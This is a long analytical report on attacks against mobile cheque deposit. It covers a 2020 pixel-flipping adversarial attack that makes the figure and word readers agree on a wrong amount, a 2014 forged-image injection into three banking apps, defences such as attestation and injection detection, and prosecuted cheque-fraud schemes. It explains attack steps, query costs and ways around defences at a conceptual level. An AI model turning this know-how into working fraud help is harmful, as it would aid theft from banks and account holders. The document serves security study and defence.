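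Banks use this software for mobile deposit. The researchers could see only the amounts and confidence scores it returned. Their access was limited and each query was expensive, which may be why they ran only their own attack here and not the rival methods they had compared on digits. The paper doesn't name the suppliers or products, and it gives a single success rate for all the cheques.

### Why both readings must give the same wrong amount

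Call the model that reads the figures F_C and the model that reads the words F_L. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2021), in *Detection and Mitigation of Cyber Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, a patent application on the same attack, set out what the attacker has to find. It is an altered image x′ and a wrong amount t that meet three conditions:

- t has the highest score in F_C(x′)
- t has the highest score in F_L(x′)
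- x′ differs from the original image in at most k pixels

The attacker also wants both scores to be as high as possible, so that the software does not flag the cheque for low confidence.

Fooling each model separately would seldom be enough, because the two wrong amounts would rarely match. Suppose one attack makes the software misread one digit of 401 in the figures, and another does the same to the words. Each of the three digits has nine wrong values, so there are 27 possible wrong amounts. If all were equally likely, the two attacks would produce the same amount once in 27 tries. Real misreadings tend to be between things that look alike, but the likely mistakes differ between figures and words. A handwritten 4 looks most like a 9, while "four" has the same first letter and length as "five".

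The attacker therefore has to choose one wrong amount and push both models towards it. An unaltered cheque may offer no good candidate, because the models usually assign very high confidence to the true amount and many products return scores for only a few of the most probable amounts. The list from the figures might contain 401, 901 and 461, and the list from the words 401, 501 and 400, so that they share only the true amount, 401.

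SCAR, the pixel-flipping attack from the digit experiments, chooses each flip by its effect on the scores, which makes it hard to target an amount missing from the list. If 701 is not on the list, a flip that brings it slightly closer to appearing there has no visible effect, so the attack cannot identify useful pixels.

### How the attack picks its amount

Balkanski and colleagues dealt with this by weakening the true reading before choosing a target. The attack cuts out the patch of the image with the figures and the patch with the words, and then works in three steps:

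1. Run the untargeted version of SCAR on each patch. This lowers the confidence in 401 and lets other amounts rise up the lists.
2. For every wrong amount, take the lower of its two scores. Choose the amount for which this lower score is highest.
3. Run the targeted version of SCAR on each patch, starting from the weakened image, and keep the flips that raise the score of the chosen amount.

Finally, the attack pastes both patches back into the cheque. The payee's name, the signature and the magnetic ink line stay as they were.

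The invented scores below show how the second step works on the $401 cheque.

| Amount | Score from the figures | Score from the words | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 (true amount) | 0.30 | 0.28 | Not eligible |
| 901 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 501 | Not listed | 0.41 | 0 |
| 701 | 0.17 | 0.15 | **0.15** |

The figures now look most like 901 and the words most like "five hundred and one", but each amount gets a low score from the other model. The attack chooses 701, which neither model ranks first but both list as a candidate. Choosing the amount with the highest total of the two scores would have given 901, at 0.42, and the last step would then have had to raise the score for 901 in words from almost zero.

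In formal terms, if xᵘ is the weakened image and y the true amount, the target is

t = the amount i ≠ y with the largest value of min(F_C(xᵘ)ᵢ, F_L(xᵘ)ᵢ).

The rule looks only at what the models find plausible. It ignores whether t is larger or smaller than the amount on the cheque.

### Nineteen cheques out of 111

The attack succeeded on 17.1 per cent of the 111 cheques. The researchers attacked only images that the software had read correctly beforehand, so ordinary misreadings do not inflate the result. The sample is small, so if the cheques were drawn at random, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 11 to 25 per cent.

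The same basic method had fooled models that read single digits almost every time. The most obvious reason for the lower success rate here is that the software compares two readings of the amount, but the commercial models may also have been harder to fool individually. The paper does not break down the 92 failures by cause. Some cheques may never have produced a wrong amount that both models listed, and on others the targeted step may have failed against one of the models.

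Balkanski and colleagues report how much work the attack took for the misreadings they classed as high-confidence. The last row of the table is derived from the two above it.

| Average per cheque | Figures | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels flipped | 11.77 | 14.85 |
| Queries | 1,615 | 8,757 |
| Queries for each flipped pixel | About 137 | About 590 |

Attacking the amount in words took only three more pixel flips than attacking the amount in figures, but more than five times as many queries. A line of handwriting has far more edge pixels than a few digits, and SCAR may have to test all of them before choosing one to flip. Attacking both readers took an average of 10,372 queries per cheque.

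The attack flipped about 27 pixels in a cheque image of several hundred thousand. The images were 1,000 pixels wide and an American personal cheque is six inches wide, so the resolution was roughly 170 dots per inch, a little coarser than the 200 that the Federal Reserve asked for. The researchers call the changes unnoticeable, although they report no test in which people looked at the cheques.

### How confident the wrong readings were

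A cheque counted as a high-confidence misreading if both models scored the wrong amount at 50 per cent or higher. Balkanski and colleagues state that 76.5 per cent of the successful attacks met this standard. No whole number of cheques out of 19 gives that percentage, since 14 would be 73.7 per cent and 15 would be 78.9 per cent.

Thirteen out of 17 would be 76.5 per cent, and the pixel counts also fit 13. Over 13 cheques, 153 flips give an average of 11.77, and 193 flips give 14.85. No other number of cheques up to 19 can give an average of 11.77. Most likely, the software misread 13 cheques with high confidence, and the percentage comes from a slightly different count of successes. If so, the attack produced a confident wrong amount on 13 of 111 cheques, or 11.7 per cent.

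Even this may overstate how many cheques a bank would have accepted. The researchers chose the 50 per cent threshold themselves, and a bank would probably set a higher one. If the scores are accurate, an amount with a score of 50 per cent is wrong half the time, far more often than banks wanted from the 1998 reader. But both models read the $401 cheque as 701 with at least 80 per cent confidence, and the patent application gives a figure of 0.909 for the amount.

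An attacker who knew the bank's threshold could keep flipping pixels until both scores passed it, but this would take more queries and make the cheque look rougher. It is unknown how many of the 19 cheques would then have passed a stricter threshold.

### Whether a success would have paid

The paper gives four examples of misread cheques, one in the main text and three in its appendix.

| True amount | Read as | Change in the figures | Change in the words | Gain for the payee |
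|---|---|---|---|---|
| $401 | $701 | 4 to 7 | "four" to "seven" | $300 |
| $562 | $862 | 5 to 8 | "five" to "eight" | $300 |
| $72 | $92 | 7 to 9 | "seventy" to "ninety" | $20 |
| $2 | $3 | 2 to 3 | "two" to "three" | $1 |

All four errors favour the payee, but this is weak evidence about the other 15, because the researchers picked the examples and the paper does not give the direction of the rest. The selection rule would also have accepted a smaller amount.

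A thief could easily change the rule to allow only larger amounts in the second step, but this would remove some of the most plausible candidates, so the attack would cause fewer misreadings. If half of the 19 misreadings went upwards, the unmodified attack would have produced a profitable error on nine or ten of the 111 cheques, before any confidence threshold was applied. The restricted attack might produce somewhat more profitable errors, because it would look for a larger amount on every cheque, including those on which the original rule chose a smaller one.

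Checking the digits against the words also seems to limit how much an attacker can add to the amount. Each of the four examples changes one digit and one word but leaves the length of the amount alone, although an extra digit would be worth far more. In the separate test on strings of digits, which had no words to match, SCAR turned 1625 into 15625. On a cheque, the same error would require the model for the words to read "one thousand" as "fifteen thousand", and none of the published cheques shows such a jump. The digit test also shows that these methods do not favour larger amounts, since two of the rival attacks turned the same 1625 into 1025.

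### From a licensed copy to a bank

The experiment stopped at the software's output, and nobody deposited an altered cheque. The table compares the conditions of the test with those of a theft on each of the five parts of a threat model.

| Part | In the experiment | In a theft from a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong amount that both models return | A larger amount, with confidence above the bank's threshold |
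| Knowledge | Confidence scores from licensed software, no view of its internals | The same scores, from a copy that behaves like the bank's |
| Means | Direct changes to the black-and-white image | An image that the app or the bank still has to process |
| Attempts | About 10,000 queries for each high-confidence success | As many on a private copy, then one deposit |
| Gain | None | The added amount, less the cost of the software, the queries and the risk |

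An attacker with a private copy of the software can make all these queries without sending anything to a bank. The copy also makes the 17.1 per cent less reassuring, because the attacker can try the method on many cheques and deposit only those that the copy misreads. Each failure uses some queries but leaves a genuine cheque that the attacker can still pay in honestly.

The attack works only if the bank's reader makes the same mistake as the attacker's copy. Flipping a dozen pixels may make one model read a 4 as a 7 while another still reads it correctly, and the attacker would learn this only after depositing the cheque. Balkanski and colleagues did not test whether a cheque altered to fool one product also fools another. The patent application mentions such transfer as a way for fraudsters to make fewer queries, but gives no figures for it. A supplier's update could cause the same problem,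 since the bank may no longer run the version that the attacker licensed.

Getting a licensed copy of the software is itself an obstacle for an attacker. The researchers bought theirs from the suppliers, but an ordinary account holder has no copy and sees only whether the bank accepts a deposit. An employee of a supplier or a bank may already have access. The experiment therefore describes the position of an insider, or of someone with an insider's help, better than that of a stranger with a cheque and a phone.

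### The reply about the camera

Balkanski and colleagues write in a footnote that an attacker can redirect the phone's camera input to an image file, which they describe as easy on Android phones. The attacker would then not have to print and photograph the cheque, steps that might not preserve the altered pixels. They did not demonstrate this, but forged images had already been tried in real deposits six years earlier, in a test of three banking apps.

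The reply answers the objection about printing well, because a file has no blur, shadows or uneven light and can hold exactly the pixels that the attacker chose. But the digit reader may not receive those pixels, since the app or the bank may still crop, straighten and resize the picture and binarise it again. If the software enlarges an image from 1,000 to 1,200 pixels wide, for example, every five columns become six, and a spot one pixel wide may grow, merge with its neighbours or disappear. In the experiment, the attack selected each flip using the reader's output for the finished black-and-white image. A thief would need flips that still work after all these processing steps, or a copy of the whole process to test them on.

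The paper's description of its method as "a powerful method to perform financial fraud" goes further than its evidence. The experiment shows that two models checking each other can agree on a wrong amount with high confidence, in products that banks relied on, after changes that a clerk might never notice. This is a real weakness that no one had shown in such products before. But fraud would also require the attack to transfer to the bank's own reader, the image to survive the app, and the errors to favour the attacker, and the researchers measured none of these.

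The paper supports the claim by citing losses of over $1.3 billion from cheque fraud in the United States in 2018. That figure shows the scale of cheque fraud but is little evidence about this method, since the paper reports no case in which a thief used it.

### The company behind the research

Two of the research's authors, the Harvard professor Yaron Singer and his former student Kojin Oshiba, founded Robust Intelligence in 2019, and the company owns the patent application. Robust Intelligence's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* describes its product, the AI Firewall, as software that learns the weaknesses of a customer's model and wraps around it to protect it from mistakes.

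The company tried early on to sell to banks. In late 2019 Singer offered JPMorgan Chase a pilot programme that exposed weaknesses in the bank's use of AI, according to Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile published by the company's investor Sequoia Capital. JPMorgan declined after one of its engineers concluded that the bank did not need such a product. The company filed its first patent application on the cheque attack in February 2020 and published the paper later that year.

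The travel company Expedia became the firewall's first buyer in September 2020, when the product was only a mock-up. Warner reports that Expedia's head of data science wanted it for quality control, perhaps even more than for security. JPMorgan Chase became a customer later. Global Venturing reported that by its public launch, the company had raised $14 million and had 15 staff and 10 clients.

When Robust Intelligence announced a further $30 million in funding, it illustrated the risks of AI with an example from fraud detection. Some suppliers' models gave entirely different results depending on whether one entry in the data had a capital letter. This happened because the data had been collected in different formats, and no attacker was involved. SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) also describes the company's main product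 as a tool for finding and fixing faults in neural networks, and names PayPal among its users. Cisco bought the company in October 2024.

A firm that sells protection against attacks on AI gains when banks take such attacks seriously, which is a reason to treat the paper's language about fraud with caution. It is a weaker reason to doubt the counts, because they include a failure rate of more than four in five, which does not help the firm sell its product. An independent repeat on commercial readers would be better evidence than guesses about motives, but it would need the suppliers' software and their permission to test it.

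### A defence that looks for an attack on both readers

The patent application by Balkanski and colleagues uses the attack to defend the bank's cheque reader. One component searches for images that fool the reader, and a firewall uses the results to screen incoming cheques. The reader stays unchanged, so a bank would not have to replace its existing software.

The check comes after the usual comparison of the two readings. An ordinary system would accept the $401 cheque at this point, because both models read it as 701 with high confidence. The proposed system runs a further review before approval, with two methods in parallel:

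- An image classifier looks at the cheque and judges whether someone has altered it. To train it, the designers run their own attack on a large number of cheques and mix the results with untouched ones.
- A monitor watches the images that arrive over time and looks for a sequence that could be part of an attack, such as many versions of the same cheque with small differences.

Each method produces a score, and a third model combines the two. The monitor can catch an attacker who is still searching, before any altered cheque works, but the classifier has to catch one who makes few queries, for instance by preparing the image on another model.

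The claims, which define what the patent would protect, follow the attack closely. The broadest covers any method that detects an altered pixel that could change how a reader interprets the image, and then alerts the reader to review it. Narrower claims cover detecting a simultaneous attack on two models, one that reads the amount in figures and one that reads the amount in words. Others cover detecting that the attacker used the untargeted version of SCAR on at least one of the models, and then the targeted version on both. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2024* lists a US patent with the same title, issued on 16 January 2024.

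Checking both amounts together makes sense because an attacker must alter both to keep the readings consistent, which leaves traces in two places. Many honest cheques have a smudge or a ragged stroke near one amount, but far fewer have odd pixels around both the 4 in the figures and the "four" in the words that push both readings towards 7. The application does not explain how the system would recognise this joint pattern, beyond training a classifier on examples and watching the queries.

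The paper also does not report how many altered cheques the system catches or how many unaltered ones it stops. A classifier trained on SCAR's output may also miss a different attack that flips other pixels. False alarms, however, would add fairly little work. If the system wrongly stopped one cheque in a thousand, clerks at a bank that handles a million cheques would have a thousand more to read, a small addition to those they already read because the software's confidence is low. When the alarm is right, the clerk sees the amount that the writer put on the cheque.

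In the 2020 attack, the researchers made their queries on licensed software, so a monitor at a bank would have recorded none of them. If they had deposited the $401 cheque, the bank would have received a single image with no suspicious history, and only the classifier could have stopped it. A monitor built into the licensed software would have recorded every query, so the supplier is better placed than the bank to notice someone preparing an attack.

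## The 2014 test of forged cheque images in three banking apps

An attacker who can replace the camera's picture can write a different amount into the image, so he does not need to fool the digit reader. In *Digital Check Forgery Attacks on Client Check Truncation Systems* (2014), Gjomemo, Malik and colleagues tried this on the Android deposit apps of three large American banks. They fed one forged image to each app, and all three cheques cleared within a business day.

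### How the researchers forged the cheques

The researchers used a Galaxy Nexus phone and changed the part of Android that passes pictures from the camera to apps. The altered system could save a photograph of a cheque and later give the app an edited file in place of a new photograph. They did not modify the apps, partly because the licence terms forbade it and partly to show that the method did not depend on any one bank's design. Two of the three banks had deliberately made their app's code hard to read, but this did not protect against a change to Android.

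To avoid harming anyone, the researchers used cheques for small amounts, and the same person wrote and received each one. They changed only the amount in figures and words, using characters already on the cheque. In the paper's illustration, the figures 67 become 76 and "sixty seven" becomes "seventy six". Their software filled the gaps with colours estimated from the surrounding paper and softened the edges of the moved characters. Each attack took about ten minutes, mostly for moving files and guiding the editing program by hand.

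The forgeries changed 0.43 per cent of the pixels on average. All three apps took images of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels from the camera, so this is about 8,300 pixels per image, some 300 times as many as the 2020 attack on commercial readers flipped. A forger can change this many because the changes can be visible as long as they look like the writer's own handwriting.

A forger who reuses only the characters in the two amounts on the $401 cheque can raise it to $404 at most, a gain of $3. The researchers' wider design removes this limit by drawing on a store of characters from other cheques by the same writer. In principle, this lets a forger add a digit as easily as change one. The researchers give the example of turning $20 into $120, but they did not test such a forgery on a bank.

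### A correct reading of a false image

The digit readers made no mistake in this test, because 76 is the correct reading of a forged image that shows $76. An adversarial example is a true image that the software misreads. The table shows both methods applied to the $401 cheque, assuming that the forger has a suitable 7 and "seven" from another cheque.

| | Forged image | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
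| Amount a person sees | $701 | $401 |
| Amount the software returns if the attack works | $701 | $701 |
| What the attacker needs from the software | An ordinary, accurate reading | The same error in figures and words |
| Preparation on a copy of the software | None | About 10,000 queries per high-confidence success in 2020 |
| What happens if a clerk looks at the image | The clerk confirms $701 | The clerk corrects the amount to $401 |

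A more accurate reader therefore helps the forger, since it is less likely to reject a forged cheque. Robust training and the proposed firewall against pixel attacks would not help the bank, because they guard against misreadings and a forged image does not cause one.

Another test suggests that people do review some deposits. Before trying the forgeries, the researchers deposited genuine cheques but typed a wrong amount into the app. The bank's server detected the mismatch and asked for the amount again. When they typed a wrong amount a second time, the server accepted it provisionally, but the bank eventually credited the account with the amount written on the cheque. Gjomemo and colleagues took this as a sign that a person steps in when the typed and written amounts disagree. A second automatic reading could have produced the same result, so the evidence for a human reviewer is indirect.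 It is also unclear how many banks behaved this way, because the paper's text describes completed trial deposits at two banks, while its results table lists a wrong-amount test at all three. A forger can avoid a mismatch by typing the amount shown on the forged cheque.

Three successes in three attempts are encouraging for an attacker, but three attempts are too few to estimate the true success rate well. Even if the rate were only about 37 per cent, three attempts would all succeed about one time in twenty. The researchers call their experiments "light-weight". A bank might examine a forged cheque for $5,000 more closely than one for a small sum, and the writer of the cheque knew about the test and had no reason to complain. The researchers told the banks about five months before submitting the paper, and all three acknowledged the problem.

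### Why paper and ink no longer protect the cheque

Cheque printers have spent decades making cheques hard to alter. Some use paper that changes visibly when a forger uses chemicals to wash off the ink. Others use ink that bleeds, or background patterns that change visibly when someone photocopies the cheque. Gjomemo and colleagues cite a success rate of close to 84 per cent for such measures on paper cheques.

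A forger who edits a photograph never touches the paper or the ink, so neither can react to the tampering. The magnetic ink at the foot of the cheque no longer protects it either, because a photograph records the shape of the characters but not their magnetism. Only the printed patterns show up in a photograph, and how clearly depends on the camera. In the researchers' photographs, an amount box 3 centimetres wide covered 296 pixels, or about ten per millimetre. At that scale, security lettering a quarter of a millimetre high would be only two or three pixels tall, too small to read.

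A forger who edits a cheque image can also undo every mistake and submit only the best version, while someone who alters a paper cheque has one or two tries before the damage shows. Afterwards the bank has no paper to examine, because the depositor keeps the cheque.

People who alter cheques by hand also benefit when a bank sees only an image of the cheque. *Detecting Fraudulent Bank Checks* notes that most banks accept scanned copies, which make it hard to recognise a signature that a criminal has scanned and printed or a change made with erasable ink.

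### What compression hides

Banks could still look for traces of editing in the image file, but some of their apps lost this evidence when compressing the image. The apps used JPEG, which divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from broad shading to fine detail. JPEG saves space by storing the strength of each pattern only roughly. At low quality settings, most of the fine patterns disappear, and the traces of an edit, such as a slight seam around a moved digit, are mostly fine detail.

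| Bank | JPEG quality of the camera image, out of 100 | Size of the camera image | Size of the image sent to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 95 | 700 KB | 80 KB |
| Bank 2 | 70 | 290 KB | 290 KB |
| Bank 3 | 30 | 210 KB | About 80 KB, estimated from network traffic |

The digits remain legible at 80 KB, so the banks could save bandwidth by compressing the images. But compression cannot fully explain why the forgeries succeeded. Bank 2 received an image as large as the one the app took from the camera, and its forged cheque also cleared. Either the bank did not look for signs of editing or its checks missed them.

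The same compression can also erase adversarial changes, because a few flipped pixels are fine detail too. The 2020 attack relies on image injection, which does not necessarily avoid this compression. In the 2014 test, the researchers injected their images before the app's own processing, so Bank 1's app compressed the forged image again before sending it. That may erase a single altered pixel, though a digit 50 pixels high survives easily. The researchers decided against replacing the image after that processing, partly because doing so risked interfering with the app.

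### Defences based on the image

Gjomemo and colleagues suggested several ways for banks to detect an edited image. One relies on tiny irregularities in the phone's camera sensor, which leave a faint pattern of noise in every photograph. The pattern is unique to the device, so a bank could record it when the customer first uses the app and check later deposits against it. The researchers noted, however, that a skilled attacker could supply doctored pictures from the start.

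A more general problem is that an attacker can estimate a camera's pattern from its published photographs and plant it in other images, as Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck explain in *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019). They examine a defence that uses the part of the pattern visible only in uncompressed images, which the camera's owner has and an outsider usually does not. This defence suits cheque deposits poorly because the banks' apps sent compressed images, and the forger is usually the phone's owner, with access to everything its camera produces.

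Another proposal was to look for signs that someone had compressed an image twice, which appear when a forger opens a JPEG file, edits it and saves it again. An app that recompresses genuine photographs leaves the same signs, so double compression alone doesn't prove forgery. The researchers also mention hidden marks that become visible when someone recompresses a picture, but the camera would have to add them before the attacker could reach the image. Sending higher-quality images would preserve more evidence, provided the bank had software to examine it.

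The bank that takes the deposit is best placed to detect forged images. It sends the paying bank a black-and-white image that lacks the original photograph's sensor noise and JPEG traces, so the paying bank's fraud software has less evidence to analyse.

Deposit limits cap the loss from each cheque, day or month even if the bank fails to detect a forgery, although in 2014 banks seemed to apply them only to individual customers. Banks can also detect a changed amount by comparing each cheque with a list from the company that issued it.

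Six years after the experiment, Malik and colleagues still described remote deposit as vulnerable to a wide range of attacks, digital forgery among them.

### What a phone can now prove about itself

The 2014 paper's most ambitious proposal was to have secure hardware in the phone sign the camera's data before any other software could change it. A bank could then reject an image with a missing or invalid signature. The chip in the Galaxy Nexus could already have supported this, but the banks would have had to rewrite their apps to use it.

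Google and Apple now offer a different kind of proof, called attestation, which concerns the app and the phone, not the picture. As Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times*, the phone creates a secret key that never leaves its secure hardware and uses it to sign a statement about the app and the state of the device. The bank's server checks the signature and decides whether to trust the request.

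Google's Play Integrity service would probably have exposed the phone used in 2014, because the researchers had installed their own operating system on it. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, since May 2025 a phone with Android 13 or later passes the standard device check only if its hardware confirms that it started a certified system from the manufacturer, with the start-up software locked. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* lists money transfers among the moments when an app might run such a check, and describes a trial feature that recognises a previously flagged phone even after a reset.

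An attacker can still get around attestation in several ways. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that the keys manufacturers load into phones sometimes leak during production, and someone with a leaked key could sign a false statement about a modified phone. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, and its developer guide, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, tells developers to have their servers check it, but no one can revoke a leaked key until the leak is discovered. Android Developers Blog (2024) announced that Play Integrity would also adjust its results when Google found evidence of compromised keys.

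Joia Neto and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that both companies' services check the app and system at or near the moment the app starts, but not the app's later behaviour. They built a prototype that continues some checks while the app runs, with roughly a tenth to a fiftieth of the computing overhead of running them in a separate process. The prototype relies on the operating system being sound, so it would not help against a phone modified like the one in 2014 unless the initial attestation had already detected the change.

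Apple claims less for its service, App Attest. In *DeviceCheck*, Apple warns that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system" and recommends using it as one part of a wider risk assessment. According to Apple's instructions for developers, an app can attach a signed assertion to each request it sends. For a cheque deposit, this signature is evidence that the genuine app sent the image, but not that the phone's camera took it.

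A bank also has to use the service and act on the result. In April 2025, MacDonald and Herwig downloaded 12,847 Android apps with "bank" in their package names. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) found no reference to Google's attestation services in 89.7 per cent of them. Only 321 apps, or 2.5 per cent, contained code for Play Integrity, and most of the others with any attestation code relied on an older service that Google had shut down in January 2025.

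These figures probably understate how well large banks are protected. The sample gives a tiny bank's app the same weight as one with millions of users, and MacDonald and Herwig found that, among apps with attestation code, those with more downloads were more likely to use Play Integrity. The sample also includes apps from outside the United States, many of which may not accept cheques. The search would have missed attestation services from phone makers such as Samsung. Even so, apps without Play Integrity did not generally compensate with other defences. About 52 per cent of them checked for signs that the user had taken full control of the system, compared with 86 per cent of apps with Play Integrity.

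### Detecting an injected image

Most recent work on image injection concerns face checks, in which customers prove their identity with a selfie or a short video. *Threats and Security Considerations*, part of the guidance on identity checks from NIST, the American standards agency, lists injection as a threat and recommends authenticating the sensor and examining incoming files for forgery. A European standard for identity checks requires independent tests of injection detection, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). A bank could use these methods for cheque deposits, although the procedure is different.

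*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method on face checks in web browsers. Attackers there often use a virtual camera, a program that poses as a real camera and supplies prepared video. The detector sends the camera commands to change its picture height and frame rate, then measures how it responds. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust, while a program can respond almost at once. In one pair of sessions, the real camera took about 60 times as long as the virtual one to switch to a height of 240 pixels.

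The researchers trained the detector on sessions drawn from a set of 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. Its results depended heavily on how many attacks they were willing to miss.

| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Suppose a bank used the most lenient of these settings on a million mobile deposits, of which 100 were injected forgeries. It would catch about 90 of the forgeries and reject about 146,000 genuine deposits. The bank would then have to ask for the paper cheque or another photograph, because a clerk reviewing the rejected images could not tell a good forgery from an ordinary cheque. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report better results with more training data and intend the detector to work alongside other checks.

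Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' detector might also have missed the 2014 attack. In that test, the phone's real camera still took a picture, but the altered system discarded it and supplied the forged file instead, so the camera could have responded to changed settings at its normal speed. The researchers state that they did not address attacks that overwrite the feed without a virtual camera.

*Selfie-Capture Dynamics* uses the phone's motion sensors as additional evidence. People move the phone slightly when they take a photograph, and a bank could compare the recorded motion with the motion it expects. The study covers selfies and uses simplified stand-ins for attacks, so its results cannot show how well this would work when a customer holds a phone over a cheque.

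Neither attestation nor injection detection can stop a forger who prints the edited cheque and photographs it with an unmodified phone. Gjomemo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of signed camera data, which would not reveal changes made to a cheque before the photograph. Printing is a small obstacle for a forger, because the new amount only has to remain legible, but a much greater one for an adversarial example. These defences therefore do more against adversarial examples than against forged amounts.

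## How cheque fraud is committed in practice

The cheque fraud that American authorities describe in most detail starts with cheques stolen from the mail. The thieves then change the payee, copy the cheque or pose as its rightful owner. In most of these schemes, they need the bank's software to read the amount correctly.

### What banks reported to the US Treasury

In February 2023 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, asked banks to put a code on any report about cheques stolen from the mail. FinCEN's *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* (2024) analyses the 15,417 coded reports that arrived over the next six months. The reports came from 841 banks, credit unions and other institutions and covered more than $688 million in transactions. The median report concerned $14,215, but some very large cases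 raised the average to $44,774.

The $688 million includes failed attempts, so it is not a measure of losses. FinCEN also warns that it may count some money twice, for instance when a thief moved it between accounts. The reports record banks' suspicions, which a court would not always confirm.

FinCEN's staff reviewed reports by hand to see what thieves had done with the stolen cheques. In about 44 per cent of cases the thieves had altered the cheque and deposited it, in 26 per cent they had used it as a template for counterfeits, and in 20 per cent they had signed it fraudulently. The shares are approximate because one report can cover several deposits made by different methods.

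FinCEN reports that thieves who altered cheques changed the payee most often and the amount second most often, usually raising it. It gives no percentages, so the share of frauds that involved a changed amount is unknown. These alterations are ordinary forgeries, which a clerk would read the same way as the software does.

The thieves preferred to deposit cheques at cash machines or remotely, such as by photographing them in an app. According to FinCEN, they wanted to avoid bank staff, who might notice a bad forgery or become suspicious of the customer. Banks rely heavily on automatic reading for such deposits, so their amount readers probably process many fraudulent cheques. But a thief who has put his own name on a cheque for $20,000 gains nothing if the software misreads the amount.

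The supply of stolen cheques is large. FinCEN, citing the US Postal Service, reports 38,500 large thefts from mailboxes and other mail containers between October 2021 and October 2022, and over 25,000 in the first half of the 2023 fiscal year. It also reports 412 robberies of mail carriers on duty in the earlier period.

### Three men who pleaded guilty in 2026

Court cases show how a cheque fraud scheme works from start to finish. A guilty plea establishes that the defendant committed the offence he admitted, but many of the details below come from prosecutors' summaries of court documents, and he may not have admitted all of them.

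From 2022 to September 2025, Chase Griffin, a member of a Los Angeles street gang, and others obtained stolen cheques, typically for tens of thousands of dollars, and altered or copied them so that they appeared payable to accomplices. Griffin recruited the accomplices on Instagram, where he posted photographs of himself with stacks of cash and advertised for people willing to lend their bank accounts. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit bank fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California describes the $2.8 million scheme in *Member of South L.A.-Based Crips Street Gang Sentenced to 9 Years*.

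One victim, a business in North Hollywood, reported in December 2023 that thieves had stolen three cheques it had mailed, worth about $84,490 in all, and that the cheques had been deposited in strangers' accounts. Images the business gave investigators showed a changed payee on each cheque. The investigators then examined one of the accounts and found an earlier deposit of about $22,487, made at a cash machine. Someone had used that cheque and another for about $29,081 to make counterfeits with the original date, cheque number and amount, but with different payees.

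The money left the account quickly through cash withdrawals, Zelle and Cash App payments, a plane ticket and card purchases at a casino. In July 2026 a federal judge sentenced Griffin to nine years in prison and ordered him to repay $307,386, about a ninth of the total prosecutors attributed to the scheme.

Pitshou Kafuku ran a similar scheme in Utah, where his own small network opened the bank accounts with false identity documents. As the IRS describes in *U.S.-Congolese citizen sentenced to nine years' imprisonment for sprawling check fraud conspiracy* (2026), he worked with people in South Africa to get cheques stolen from the mail. The network deposited the cheques, then withdrew the money as cash, moved it to other fraudulent accounts or spent it on heavy equipment bound for Africa.

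In his plea statement, which Wixom (2026) quotes in *Ringleader of 'sprawling' check fraud scheme handed 9 years in prison*, Kafuku admitted opening about 39 accounts and depositing or helping to deposit about 131 cheques, payable to about 62 victims, for some $1.7 million. That averages about $13,000 per cheque. The original charges also alleged payments to businesses in China and Singapore, which his quoted statement does not mention. Neither account of the case reports that anyone changed the amount on a cheque or explains how investigators first noticed the group.

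FDIC OIG's *Convicted Felon Fraud Promoter Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the inspector general of the agency that insures American bank deposits, describes the case of Shamarri Brooks in Atlanta. He recruited account holders on social media, wrote their names on stolen cheques as payees and deposited the cheques at cash machines. He also sold fraud tutorials and images of stolen cheques. He and his associates stole cheques with a face value of $6,574,288, which should not be treated as the amount lost. He pleaded guilty to bank fraud and aggravated identity theft, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison in August 2026.

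Investigators found more than 600 stolen cheques at Brooks's home, according to FDIC OIG's *Fraud Promoter Pleads Guilty to Federal Bank Fraud Charges*. There is no evidence that he cashed any of them, so the $6.6 million in stolen cheques led to no known loss.

### How often thieves change the amount

In some recent cases the thieves apparently did not alter the face of the cheque. Eight people in New Jersey pleaded guilty in July and August 2026 to a conspiracy in which they posed as the businesses and individuals named on stolen cheques. According to the IRS's *Eight individuals plead to roles in $11 million bank fraud conspiracy* (2026), the group deposited or tried to deposit over 100 cheques worth over $11 million, many of them tax refunds from the US Treasury.

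Other cases still consist mostly of allegations. An indictment in Brooklyn describes fake cheques made out to recruited account holders, who allegedly withdrew the cash in person. Two defendants have pleaded guilty, according to the IRS's *Eight defendants, including current and former New York City correction officers* (2026). In Los Angeles, prosecutors allege that three people forged signatures on the backs of stolen Treasury cheques or altered names and addresses, according to the IRS's *Aspiring rapper among 3 defendants charged* (2026). The USPS inspector general's *Thirteen Indicted in Albany-Based Bank Fraud Conspiracy* (2026) describes an alleged scheme in which the leader bribed a postal employee for cheques and the group tried to deposit copies of them.

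| Case | Legal position in early December 2026 | Reported change to the cheque | Total in the case | Money known or alleged to have been obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin, California | Guilty plea, sentenced | Payee | $2.8 million | No total given; $307,386 in restitution |
| Kafuku, Utah | Guilty plea, sentenced | None reported | About $1.7 million | About $1.7 million |
| Brooks, Georgia | Guilty plea, sentenced | Payee | $6.6 million | None known |
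| New Jersey group | Eight guilty pleas, sentencing due this month | None reported | Over $11 million | No figure given |
| Brooklyn group | Two guilty pleas, the rest alleged | Whole cheque invented | Over $3 million | Over $500,000 |
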